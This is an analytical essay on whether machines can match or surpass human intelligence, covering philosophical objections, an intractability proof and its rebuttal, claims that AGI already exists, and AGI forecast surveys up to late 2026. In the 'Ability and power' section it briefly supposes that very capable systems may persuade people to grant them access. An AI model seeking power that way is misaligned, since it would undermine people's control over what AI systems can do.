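Chalmers offers two arguments that people could reproduce human thinking. The emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain, like every other organ, appears to consist of parts that interact according to physical laws. Engineers could simulate such a system as closely as they liked by simulating its parts in enough detail, and a close enough simulation of a brain would behave roughly as its owner does. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, ought to manage it faster. The emulation argument is better, because creatures can only ask this question on a planet where evolution succeeded, so they can infer little from its success here about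 how much luck it needed.

Emulation alone wouldn't take machines past human level, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent. To go further, developers need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an obvious candidate. Someone who thinks machines can't surpass humans would have to hold that people are already at a peak of intelligence, or that their ability to build minds stops at exactly their own level. Either would be a strange coincidence. The human brain has to fit through a pelvis at birth and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre doesn't have these limits.

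Chalmers's premise about research is modest. He allows centuries for human-level AI and sets aside cases in which disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the work, so neither a crash in AI investment nor the failure of today's language models would refute the premise.

### Bodies, tacit knowledge and complex systems

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the system can't prove, and Lucas held that a human can see that the sentence is true. The usual reply is that a human can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody could establish that for a system as complicated as a mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm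 captures. Chalmers replies that if brains use such processes, engineers could build devices that use them too, and that the affirmative argument doesn't require an ordinary computer.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Even if they are right, machines could still surpass humans, because the definitions forecasters use all concern performance. A machine that produced better research than any scientist would have surpassed scientists at research whether or not it understood that research. The objection Chalmers treats as most important is that something nonphysical helps to drive human behaviour and that engineers can't reproduce it. He finds little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

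In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the philosopher Fjelland revived Hubert Dreyfus's argument from the 1970s that an important part of human knowledge is tacit. People can ride a bicycle, or notice that a colleague is upset, without being able to explain how, so they can't write the knowledge into a program. Fjelland also argues that computers "are not in the world", since they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act among other people.

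The point about tacit knowledge was very damaging to the AI of Dreyfus's day, when programmers wrote the rules by hand, but it is much less damaging to systems that learn from examples. Nobody can state all the rules of idiomatic English, yet language models write it. Fjelland knew about deep learning and judged that it had not brought general AI much closer, which was a defensible view in 2020, but the article also calls general AI impossible in principle. That claim has to rely on embodiment, which doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Even if general intelligence requires a body and experience of the world, engineers can give a machine a body and let it spend years in a household or a workshop. The objection is more useful for predicting where machines will be weak. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and text is a poor source for things that people never write down.

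Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue on mathematical grounds that computers cannot emulate human intelligence. They say that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Smith said "An AGI is impossible" when the first edition appeared, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022). He and Landgrebe hold that engineers cannot even build a machine that rivals a crow. The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called the book formidable and its master argument original.

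They have a point about prediction. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error $\delta_0$ grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ describes how fast neighbouring states drift apart. If the largest tolerable error is $\Delta$, a prediction is useful only until

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about $6.9/\lambda$ to that time. If the brain behaves like this, nobody will ever compute what a particular person will be thinking next month.

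Reproducing intelligence doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular brain will do. Two weather simulations with slightly different starting points soon diverge, but both still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an emulated brain that diverged from the original would probably still act like the same person on a different day. Most AI developers don't model the brain anyway. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats every grandmaster without modeling how grandmasters think.

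A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could argue that the obstacle is the complexity of the world rather than that of the brain. Economies and conversations are complex systems too, and no collection of past data fully represents what they will do next. This is a real difficulty for machine learning, but people face it too, unless brains have some source of information about the future other than past experience. People still cope well enough to set the standard that machines supposedly cannot reach.

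### What "better at everything" could mean

Chalmers defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average person, and superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. After a talk by Chalmers, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had consistently refused to define these terms. Chalmers's paper does define them, but its definitions assume that a scale of intelligence exists.

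Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects that assumption. LeCun holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general because people can't imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. He supports this with a count. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, a visual task that ends in a yes or a no is a function from a million bits to one bit, and there are

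$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

such functions. A description of all the brain's connections might take about $10^{15}$ bits, so brains can realise at most $2^{10^{15}}$ of them, a vanishingly small share. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, makes a similar point with a thought experiment: a human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days, because much of what it does well depends on having a human body and a human upbringing.

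In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that time and memory are always limited, and that people are horribly inefficient at most computational problems. LeCun is right, but nearly all the functions in the count are random tables with no pattern, and nobody would want a mind that could compute them.

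For the question of surpassing humans, it hardly matters who wins this exchange. Let $D$ be the set of things people do, $h_i$ the best human performance at activity $i$, and $m_i$ the best performance by a machine. Machines surpass humans in every domain if

$$m_i > h_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } D.$$

Surpassing humans in every domain requires neither a common scale of intelligence nor any ability outside the human range. If human abilities are as specialised as LeCun believes, $D$ is a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, and machines have fewer tasks to master.

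The criticism is stronger against the step from "more intelligent" to "better at everything". Chalmers anticipated it with a version of the argument that doesn't use the concept of intelligence. If some capacity, such as programming, makes a system better at building systems with even more of that capacity, then progress in it would also improve any abilities that correlate with it, but not the rest. Chalmers thought such a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy. A machine could therefore be far better than any human at research but only mediocre at nursing.

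The inequality also fails for trivial reasons. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a machine can't do better than an attentive child. No human or machine can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. Some roles, such as juror, require a human by definition. A more defensible claim is that machines could at least equal people everywhere and exceed them wherever there is room to improve.

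### The intractability theorem

In 2024 the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that often enough responds to a new situation as a human might. If $p$ is its chance of doing so, the requirement is

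$$p \ge g + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ is the size of the problem, and $g$ is the success rate of random guessing, which equals the share of all possible behaviours that would pass as human. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ must be at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$, so with $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 2$ the program could beat random guessing by only one in a million and still pass. Ingenia may fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

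The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to this problem would also solve one that computer scientists already know to be hard. In the hard problem, someone receives samples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a short program predicts every output perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the outputs must be predictable, and if repeated attempts failed, they almost certainly aren't. An efficient way of learning human behaviour would therefore solve the hard problem efficiently, which nearly all computer scientists believe to be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that any AI systems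 built in the short run are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but their formal proof requires the learning method to work for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It leaves open whether some method can learn how people behave.

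To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "human cognition" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make that task intractable too, although neural networks learned it more than a decade ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The mistake resembles calling one puzzle unsolvable because puzzles of its type can be hard.

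To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, and Guerzhoy sees several barriers to this. Human behaviour is highly structured; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards certain patterns, and the right bias can make a hopeless search easy, as it did for images. Some behaviour really is unlearnable, such as the messages people encrypt with a secret random key, but nobody thinks a machine has to predict those to be intelligent. A summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, describes the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". With that qualification the result looks sound, but it is no longer an argument against general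 AI, because every practical learning method makes such assumptions.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that general AI is possible, and a better intractability proof may yet appear. But that proof would have to account for children, who pick up human behaviour from a few years of examples, so at least one combination of starting bias and data is good enough. Even a sound proof would apply only to learning by imitation. It wouldn't cover a program that practises against itself, or one that a proof checker rewards for correct steps, because neither is trained to reproduce what people do.

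### "Never" and "not by current methods"

Surveys often don't distinguish people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible from those who think today's methods won't produce it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. More than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need a substantial amount of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules.

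None of this is evidence that general AI will never arrive. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" while believing that adding one new idea to present methods would be enough. Many apparently did expect general AI eventually. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers answering the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave even odds of HLMI by 2042. Chollet doubts the industry's current method but not that AGI is possible. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, recalls Chollet saying in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

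The AAAI question has also become harder to interpret. In early 2025, "scaling up current AI approaches" suggested training bigger models on more text. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning and agents, so two researchers who gave the same answer in 2025 could easily disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is a scaled-up version of the approaches they were asked about.

A newer poll does include "never" as an answer. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives these results:

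| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI exist? | It already does | 22.3% |
| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |
| | Never | 3.9% |
| What does AGI require? | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | Current methods may be enough | 26.2% |
| | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

The 3.9% who answered "never" amount to four people. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of the field, which the report doesn't suggest, the 22.3% could be off by about eight percentage points either way. The small "never" group is still informative, because a sample would have to be very skewed to miss a large group of researchers who think AGI is impossible. The poll defined superintelligence as AI well beyond the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who think a breakthrough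 is needed rises to 69.6% for superintelligence, and that only 5.9% think it already exists.

In the table, about 23 people said that AGI exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least three respondents therefore said that AGI has arrived without choosing the answer that current methods are enough. They may have understood AGI differently in the two questions.

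The AAAI's 76% and the Cybernews poll's 52.4% come from different samples and different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds. Both polls suggest that many researchers doubt current methods but few believe that no method will ever work.

### The claim that general AI already exists

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Both also profit when people believe that AGI has arrived. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting had told Fortune (2025) that companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off".

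Academics without products to sell have argued for the same conclusion with more care. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) assume that humans have general intelligence. They call denying this coherent but too far removed from most discussion of AI. Because general intelligence varies in degree from person to person, they argue, a fair test can't demand perfection or mastery of every field. As behavioural evidence, they cite a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Language models have also done very well in mathematics, science, coding and creative writing. They conclude, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist by "reasonable standards".

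They argue that a hypothesis stops being a scientific theory and becomes a dogma when critics keep revising it to predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved. This is a fair complaint about some of the sceptical literature. No human meets the strictest definitions of AGI, so a machine that fails to meet them may still be as general as a person.

Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks doesn't amount to general intelligence, because a benchmark measures specific abilities under controlled conditions. He can partly answer the charge of moving the boundary, since he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks in advance and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Critics who make such commitments are worth listening to because they can be proved wrong. One could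 also object that behaviour is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a language model than in a person, since the model learned from enormous amounts of human behaviour.

Whether general AI exists today depends mostly on the definition. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case that it does if the standard is the behaviour of an ordinary adult, with no requirement for a body or lasting memory, but not under the definitions most forecasters use. If they are right, nobody needs the emulation argument to show that machines can reach human level, because one already has. Surpassing people in every domain would still be a separate and much harder achievement.

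### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

The AGI Society notes that OpenAI disclosed its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

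If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine what people have already written. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, so the solution can't have been in the training data. A correct proof would also make Lucas's and Penrose's arguments much less interesting. The Gödelian claim that any given formal system leaves some true sentence unprovable would still hold. But Lucas and Penrose wanted to show that human mathematical insight exceeds what machines can do, which would be difficult to maintain if a machine had solved a problem that defeated every human who tried.

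If an AI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem, van Rooij and colleagues could accept the result without changing their theorem, since finding a proof is not the same as behaving like a human. But their word "decoy" would look badly chosen, because the system would be doing more than looking clever, whatever it revealed about human cognition.

The proof bears on tacit knowledge to the extent that the model chose its own approach, because a mathematician's sense of which approach is promising is knowledge that nobody can write down. The proof has almost no bearing on embodiment, because mathematics doesn't require a body. It also doesn't directly answer Landgrebe and Smith, because a theorem about the equations of fluid flow doesn't make a turbulent river, let alone a brain, any easier to model.

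Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, which gives machines an advantage there that they lack in most work. The scores that OpenAI reports for Astra fit this pattern. According to the AGI Society, the model reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra's near-perfect score in mathematics was therefore not matched in office work, though the figures don't show how people would do and so can't prove that it is below human level in its weaker subjects. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, but warned against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

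Someone who believed in 2020 that machines would never do original mathematics now has good reason to give up that belief, and to be less confident about similar claims for other fields with checkable answers. Progress in mathematics gives much less reason to drop doubts about nursing, plumbing or running a company, because the evidence for those has to come from the work itself.

### Ability and power

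The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but question whether capability alone would make it powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but vastly more power, because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. By the same reasoning, a machine that outscored everyone on every test would have only the power that its access to money, equipment and people gave it.

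A machine that was better than humans at every task would not necessarily control events, though scenarios of superintelligence often move from the first idea to the second. A machine might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it worked. Even a brilliant plan for a city's transport would need a council to vote for it and crews to do the roadworks. In some domains, the pace or randomness of the world limits performance, so extra ability soon stops helping.

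The argument is less reassuring as a prediction about who will hold power. Very capable systems may persuade people to grant them access, and competing companies have reasons to grant it even without persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can choose and enforce limits on access, much as they already do with other dangerous technology. That choice is separate from advances in AI, since a firm that lets its agents approve payments gives them more power even if their capabilities haven't changed.

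## When experts and forecasters expect it

Most published dates for general AI, including nearly all of those below, are for when machines will be able to do the work, not when people will let them do it. The delay between the two could be long. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on a widely read blog, gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only even odds that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that ability.

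### What a median date means

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a defined level of AI arrives. If $T$ is that year, the forecaster's curve is

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

and the median is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Astral Codex Ten puts 25% on AI of the kind just described by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Each of the seven years up to the median therefore gets about 3.6 percentage points, and each of the next eleven about 2.3. The median divides the probability in half, but it isn't the likeliest year.

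The average date falls well after the median because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. The blogger puts a quarter of the probability after 2045, partly to leave room for being fundamentally wrong about everything. For anyone who gives "never" some probability, the average isn't finite. Forecasters mostly report medians for that reason.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the group's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, an average rise of two percentage points a year. The median of 2047 means that the group thought HLMI was as likely to arrive before that date as after it. They gave perhaps a 1–2% chance to its arriving in 2047 itself. A finance ministry that plans only for 2047 ignores the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which may matter more to its plans than the median does.

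### What AI researchers said in October 2023

Grace and colleagues collected those answers between 5 and 24 October 2023 but published them in a journal two years later. The respondents had not yet seen models trained to reason step by step, or agents that could do much useful work, so it would be misleading to treat their answers as opinions from 2025.

Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, assuming that science continues without major disruption. A smaller group surveyed a year earlier had given a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The new survey moved the 50% date 13 years earlier, to 2047. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

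The two dates moved by different numbers of years, but both came about a third closer. Seen from 2023, the older survey's dates were 6 and 37 years away, and the new survey's were 4 and 24. Both would have shifted this way if people had come to expect everything to happen 50% faster. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, interprets the change as a sign that ChatGPT, released between the two surveys, had surprised the experts as much as everyone else.

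The researchers disagreed widely in both years. The confidence interval around the group's curve was narrower in 2023 only because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise but did not mean that opinions were closer together. In all three surveys, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America.

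A newer wave exists, but its results are hard to find. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. By January 2026 the AI Impacts blog had added a guide to the survey's methods but no new dates. The Hungarian site Portfolio attributes a median of 2042 to a survey in December 2024. That date would fit the trend, but AI Impacts also published a reanalysis of its 2023 data that month, and a journalist could have confused the two. Until the full results appear, 2042 is best treated as a second-hand figure.

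### How wording moves the date

The headline date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups of researchers whose forecasts were 17 years apart. Those who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put the 50% point at 2057. Even 2057 is earlier than the combined forecast made in 2022.

Part of the gap may come from the curve-fitting. Someone who answers 15%, 35% and 70% for the three dates places even odds somewhere between 2043 and 2073, and the exact year depends on the curve fitted to those answers. People may also find it easier to give a cautious 15% for "ten years" than a cautious year for "50%". Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't limited to one sample.

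The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is far larger. Respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns every occupation rather than every task, a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is 69 years after the one for HLMI, although the two should be close together because HLMI should bring FAOL with it.

Different random groups seem to have answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any one respondent was inconsistent. The questions were also introduced differently. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. Before giving a date for FAOL, 774 people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that. Thinking about such a job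 first could easily have led people to give a later date for FAOL. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

Most researchers probably have no settled date and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. The FAOL date is especially sensitive to small changes in opinion because the curve is so flat. It rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2037 and 2116, so a five-point change in the group's opinion would move the date by ten years or more. The same change would move the HLMI date by two or three years. Indeed, the FAOL median went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023, while the HLMI median never moved later.

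A third calculation weakly supports the earlier date. The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the median field would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

### What the LEAP panel said in 2026

LEAP is the most recent large panel to give dates, in its eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation at a limited cost, but the footnote's wording is stricter, which leaves some doubt about how panellists understood the definition.

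Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that general AI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panellists also gave the year in which they would expect this if it happened at all. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

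The dates are conditional: they apply only to futures in which the event happens this century. To get the overall chance by year $t$, one multiplies,

$$P(T \le t) = P(T \le 2100) \times P(T \le t \mid T \le 2100).$$

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the year with even odds is around 2057. The remaining 20% includes futures in which general AI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but half of the panel does not acknowledge it.

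Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to the first part may not have the median answer to the second. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the conditional chance for 2050 at 80%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 76%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. If the experts had ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would have given the exact result. People who feel sure that general AI is coming probably tend to expect it sooner, so the error here may be small, but checking that would require the individual answers.

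In the same round, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Experts therefore seem to expect a gap of some twenty years between that milestone and AI that beats good professionals in every desk job. On average, they give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but that is well above the 20% or so they give to general AI by 2039, so many of them must think that AI could transform society without first meeting the panel's definition of general AI.

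### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute's article reports a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", but omits the condition and the fact that panellists were predicting agreement among themselves. The institute had already made a similar mistake in its first LEAP report, which presented 23% as the chance of rapid progress when it was an expected share of panellists. It had to correct that in November 2025.

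titotal explained the error by separating three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose "rapid". The report's main text presented the figure as an answer to the first question and its footnote as an answer to the second, but the survey question was the third. The description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, so it is understandable that some panellists also lost track. David Mathers, a superforecaster, said in a comment that he had misread the question.

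The correct answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. For the expert in the earlier example, who thinks rapid progress 23% likely, the best answer is the mean, 36%, under squared error, but the median under absolute error. The median is 20%, the share the expert expects if progress isn't rapid. LEAP used squared error, but hardly any respondents work out halfway through a long survey that they should therefore give the mean.

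Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, defended asking panellists to predict each other's answers. He gave the example of a stubborn forecaster, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. If researchers ask Bob what his peers will say, they can still learn from him and reward him for being right. The reply was that one answer can't separate two beliefs, because a forecaster who says 50% may think that progress is a coin toss or that the panel will vote at random. The institute also corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that its main findings stood. That seems fair, since the problem concerned one question out of 18.

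A commenter under the same post complained separately that LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 may anchor respondents. Even the slowest has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, whereas the forecasting site Metaculus, not known for pessimism about AI, forecast a reliable general household robot for mid-2032. Respondents who already find the slow scenario optimistic have no slower option to choose, and may shift towards a faster view of what is normal.

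The spring 2026 question is better than the 2025 one because it is about an event that will either happen or not, and because a majority vote is less noisy than a share. But some panellists will want months of evidence before they agree that a system beats good professionals in every desk occupation, and a few will never agree. The panellists therefore presumably expect the technology itself somewhat earlier than the vote.

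### A group that expected HLMI by 2030

A survey by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the website AI Digest produced a much earlier date. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. The respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

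The 2030 date is a median of medians. Each person named the year by which they thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving, and half named 2030 or earlier. Ninety per cent named 2040 or earlier, but this doesn't imply a 90% probability of HLMI by 2040, because each person may have thought it quite likely that HLMI would arrive later than the date they named.

The definition of HLMI is also a little uncertain. The AI Futures Project describes it as better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes the longer definition from the AI Impacts surveys, under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and takes it to include robotics. The quoted wording is more reliable, but if the people who ran the survey remember HLMI as covering only cognitive tasks, some respondents may have read it that way too.

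Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community, but it is not common among AI researchers as a whole.

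The AI Futures Project notes that the group's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. But people whose median fell after 2030 forecast the benchmarks as accurately as people with earlier medians, so a good record on benchmarks favours neither side. Two people can expect the same test scores and disagree by decades about what the scores mean for work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for general AI was around 2031 at one point, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who had argued publicly that it was several decades away.

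### Legg, Hassabis and Erdil in late 2026

An individual forecaster can be asked what they meant, which is an advantage. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is his term for a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can, so he thinks a machine with the abilities of an ordinary adult, though not necessarily those of an exceptional one, is more likely than not within about a year.

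Demis Hassabis uses a higher standard. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. One test he has proposed is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. This is a much harder milestone than Legg's, yet Hassabis expects it only a year or two later. He gave no probability, so his range could be a best guess or a near certainty.

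In a debate on 27 November, published by Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. If "several decades" still described his view at the start of the year, he has moved much closer to the others. He also disagrees with Legg less than the dates suggest, because a person could consistently give 65% to AI that matches an ordinary adult before 2028, 20% to AI that surpasses the best experts before 2029, and 50% to the automation of all work by 2040.

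### Why the dates differ

| Respondents | Asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |
| AI Digest respondents | Winter 2024–25 | HLMI | 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
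| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognition | 2028–2029, no probability given |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the others, but not all the differences in the table. LEAP's milestone should be easier to reach than HLMI because it excludes physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. Yet LEAP's experts, who answered two and a half years after the researchers surveyed in 2023 and after a great deal of progress, gave a date for a 50% chance that was about ten years later.

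Several differences in method tend to make LEAP's date later than the date for HLMI. LEAP requires a product to be on the market and a majority of the panel to recognise it, while HLMI only has to be feasible. LEAP also lets panellists say that it may not happen this century, whereas the curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers always reaches 100% eventually, which rules out "never". Finally, AI Impacts averages whole curves while LEAP takes the middle answer, which can give different dates even when opinions are identical.

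The choice of respondents probably matters as much. AI researchers in 2023 and the people AI Digest recruited a little over a year later were apparently given the same definition of HLMI, but their medians are 17 years apart. Some of that gap is due to the date. If the researchers' median really was 2042 in December 2024, the gap between two groups answering at almost the same time was 12 years. People who subscribe to a newsletter about fast AI progress are more likely to expect fast AI progress. Their median doesn't represent expert opinion in general, though they aren't necessarily wrong, since people who expect something important may well study it harder. LEAP leans in another direction because it includes economists and policy specialists, who may give more weight to the slow parts of the economy.

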